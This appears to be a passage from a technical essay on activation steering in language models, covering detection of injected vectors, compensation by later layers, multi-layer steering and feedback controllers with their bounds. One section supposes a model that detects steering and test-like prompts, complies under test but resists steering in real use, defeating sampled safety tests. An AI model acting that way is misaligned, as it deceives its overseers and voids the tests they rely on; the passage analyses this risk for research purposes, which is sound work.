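A low detection rate doesn't imply a small effect. A model injected with a "vegetables" vector may write about vegetables in every reply and never report an injection. The inequality applies to each prompt separately, so a report in answer to a question about injected thoughts doesn't show that the same vector changes an answer about cooking.

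Nor does the output limit what the network can register internally. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, offers a way to measure the internal evidence. For each latent of a sparse autoencoder, let p and q be how often it is active in two sets of activations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for that latent is

j = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2,

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. It measures how much the latent's state reveals about which set an activation came from. A latent that is active 20% of the time in one set and 80% in the other gives 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

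Morise uses the sum over latents to design steering vectors, and finds that steering a single layer also changes this sum in later layers. The rest of the network therefore has access to traces of the intervention. The sum doesn't bound detection, though, because several latents may carry the same evidence and the model may use none of it.

### When tests stop predicting use

The 300-prompt test assumes that the model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same kind of prompt from a customer. A model that can detect steering might break this assumption. Suppose it behaves as intended when it detects a steering vector and the prompt looks like a test, but otherwise works against the steering. All 300 artificial test prompts could then meet the bound, but the 1% limit would not apply to customers' prompts, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

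The same problem affects predictions between tested strengths. After training to detect steering, Gemma 2 9B reported none of the steering vectors at strength 0.5 and 94% of them at strength 2. If a model changed its behaviour whenever it detected a vector, the effect could change abruptly between these strengths, and a straight line through the two measurements would miss that change.

A bound proved for every prompt and intervention strength would hold despite detection, because a network that acts on what it detects still computes a fixed function, which the proof covers. Detection invalidates only bounds inferred from samples. Drawing test prompts from real traffic would remove some of the clues that let the model tell a test from ordinary use.

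None of the detection studies found a model behaving this way. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report steering became easier to steer on factual questions. Still, some models can report injections and others behave differently when they believe they are in a test, which suggests that a model could use detection strategically.

### Removing backups and choosing the dose

An engineer can try to prevent compensation by disabling the backups together with the main component. This raises the lower bound only if the list of backups is complete for every prompt, and the best search so far produces only a shortlist. Joint ablation can also overshoot, so the effect may exceed the upper bound instead of falling below the lower one. In Pythia-2.8B, the ablated component contributed 0.89 logits directly, but ablating it with the backup and suppressing heads frozen caused a loss of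 1.77 logits.

Calibrated doses address a different source of variation. Ahmad and colleagues can set a neuron to the midpoint between its values on two opposite statements, so that each prompt receives the same relative change. But a customer's message doesn't come with an opposite version, so a developer usually can't compute the midpoint.

Calibrating a steering vector means choosing its strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that developers mostly do this by trial and error, and it offers a theory of how strength changes next-token probabilities.

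*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) searches over layers and strengths for the largest behavioural gain that keeps the loss of ability within limits. It judges each setting by a lower confidence bound on the change in benchmark scores, so if a score falls by 1 point with an uncertainty of 2 points either way, it counts the loss as 3. This guards against choosing settings that looked harmless by chance. However, the limit applies to the loss on a whole benchmark, not on each prompt. The paper describes the result as an "operating frontier" rather than a "universal control knob".

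### Steering at several layers

If later layers weaken a push, a developer can push again at those layers. Suppose each layer keeps a fraction c of any push it receives. We can then compare a single push of 1 unit at the first of 20 layers with pushes of 1 unit in the same direction at all 20.

| Fraction kept per layer (c) | One push | Twenty pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 20 |
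| 1.2 | 32 | 187 |

If c varies between 0.8 and 1.2 from prompt to prompt, the strongest effect of a single push is about 2,200 times the weakest. With twenty pushes, it is 38 times the weakest. Repeated steering should therefore make effects more even, but it also increases the largest effect, so the developer has to reduce the steering strength.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) based their *CircuitSteer* method on this principle. Separate vectors for each layer can point in conflicting directions, so they look for pairs of sparse autoencoder latents in successive layers that are active on the same inputs and have similar directions. They keep the pairs that occur more often with the target behaviour than without it, average the latents' directions at each layer, and add the vectors for all layers at once. They argue that this stops the residual stream from drifting back between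 interventions.

CircuitSteer and eight other methods were tested on eight combinations of model and behaviour, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A result counted only if the behaviour fell by at least 0.02 and the text stayed reasonably fluent. Only CircuitSteer met both conditions in all eight cases, but it often did not have the largest effect. For example, it reduced sycophancy in Llama by 0.156, while an older method that steers selected attention heads reduced it by 0.356.

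Comparing single-layer and multi-layer versions of ordinary contrastive steering better isolates the effect of the number of layers. The multi-layer version did better in four of the five cases where both qualified. In Gemma, for example, it reduced toxicity by 0.070, compared with 0.022 for the single-layer version. These tests measured behaviour and fluency on 100 prompts per dataset, so they don't show that compensation made single-layer steering do worse.

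Patrawala and colleagues propose another option, still untested, which is to steer along directions that later layers don't cancel. This would work best if each layer treated the same directions alike on every prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) scored the similarity of layer Jacobians across prompts in Gemma-2-2B, from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only around 0.5 in middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject. The score covers only the directions along which a layer responds most strongly. It is still unknown whether a direction that later layers don't cancel on one prompt also goes uncancelled on another.

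### Feedback during generation

A thermostat doesn't need to know how fast a house loses heat, because it measures the temperature and responds. Feedback could deal with compensation in the same way. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, analyse steering in these terms. Their error e is the gap between the average activations for the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. In one dimension, it changes from layer k to the next as

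e(k+1) = a × e(k) − a × u(k) + w,

where u is the steering push, a is how much of the gap the layer passes on, and w is a disturbance that the push doesn't control.

Ordinary steering makes the push proportional to the gap. With a = 1, w = 1 and u = 0.5e, the gap settles at 2, where each layer's correction balances the disturbance. A stronger push reduces the gap but never closes it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add an integral term, proportional to the sum of past gaps, which grows until it cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can reach. This tends to overshoot, so they also add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the gap is changing and damps the overshoot. They prove that the gap stays bounded if the proportional gain is in a suitable range and the integral and derivative gains are small enough.

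The proof concerns the average gap over a dataset. The method computes its vectors from that dataset beforehand, so it doesn't adjust to individual prompts at run time. Skifstad and colleagues call it effectively open-loop. A real model also has only a few dozen layers in which the error can settle.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the method reduced toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. When Skifstad and colleagues ran it on Qwen-2.5-14B, the rate was 3.52%, no better than the 3.26% without steering. A version that measured the activations during generation reduced the rate to 0.60%. This is consistent with those live measurements helping, but the two versions also had different targets.

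Skifstad and colleagues' own method measures the strength of a feature at every layer for each new token. If v is the feature's direction, z the residual stream and β* the target strength, the push is

u = (β* − v · z) × Kv.

K is a matrix, computed in advance from the layers' Jacobians, that balances missing the target against pushing too hard. If an earlier layer has cancelled part of the steering, v · z is further from the target and the next push is larger. This corrects for any compensation that shows up along v, but not for compensation that reaches the output by another route.

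The method reduced the rate of toxic continuations from 3–5% to 0.12–0.22% in four models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Steering against toxicity hardly changed general knowledge scores, but steering Qwen-2.5-14B towards truthful answers lowered its general knowledge score from 78.8% to 71.7%.

The same paper contains the nearest thing to a formal bound on activation steering in an ordinary language model. At each layer, the distance from the target is at most the starting error plus the errors that the linear approximation adds along the way, each multiplied by how much later layers can stretch it. Calculating the bound requires a value for how curved each layer's response is, and Skifstad and colleagues used the largest curvature in a sample of runs. The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but a prompt with a more strongly curved response than any in the sample could still break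 it. The bound also applies only to the strength of an internal feature, and the text may change in ways that the feature doesn't capture.

Other controllers give guarantees under similar conditions. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains a classifier to mark some internal states as safe and corrects the model during generation whenever it approaches the boundary of those states. The guarantee depends on the classifier, which may mark a state as safe even though it leads to harmful text. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses feedback to decide at which tokens to apply a fixed total amount of steering. Its controller is provably stable for a range of gains if the response to steering is linear, but measured responses flatten under strong interventions.

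Feedback can also act on finished text. Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write a story at a given level of formality, told them their score after each attempt, and asked again. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level of formality from at least 90% of starting prompts by the fifth attempt, while SmolLM3-3B could not. The two successful models often overshot the target, even though each feedback message gave both the requested and the actual score.
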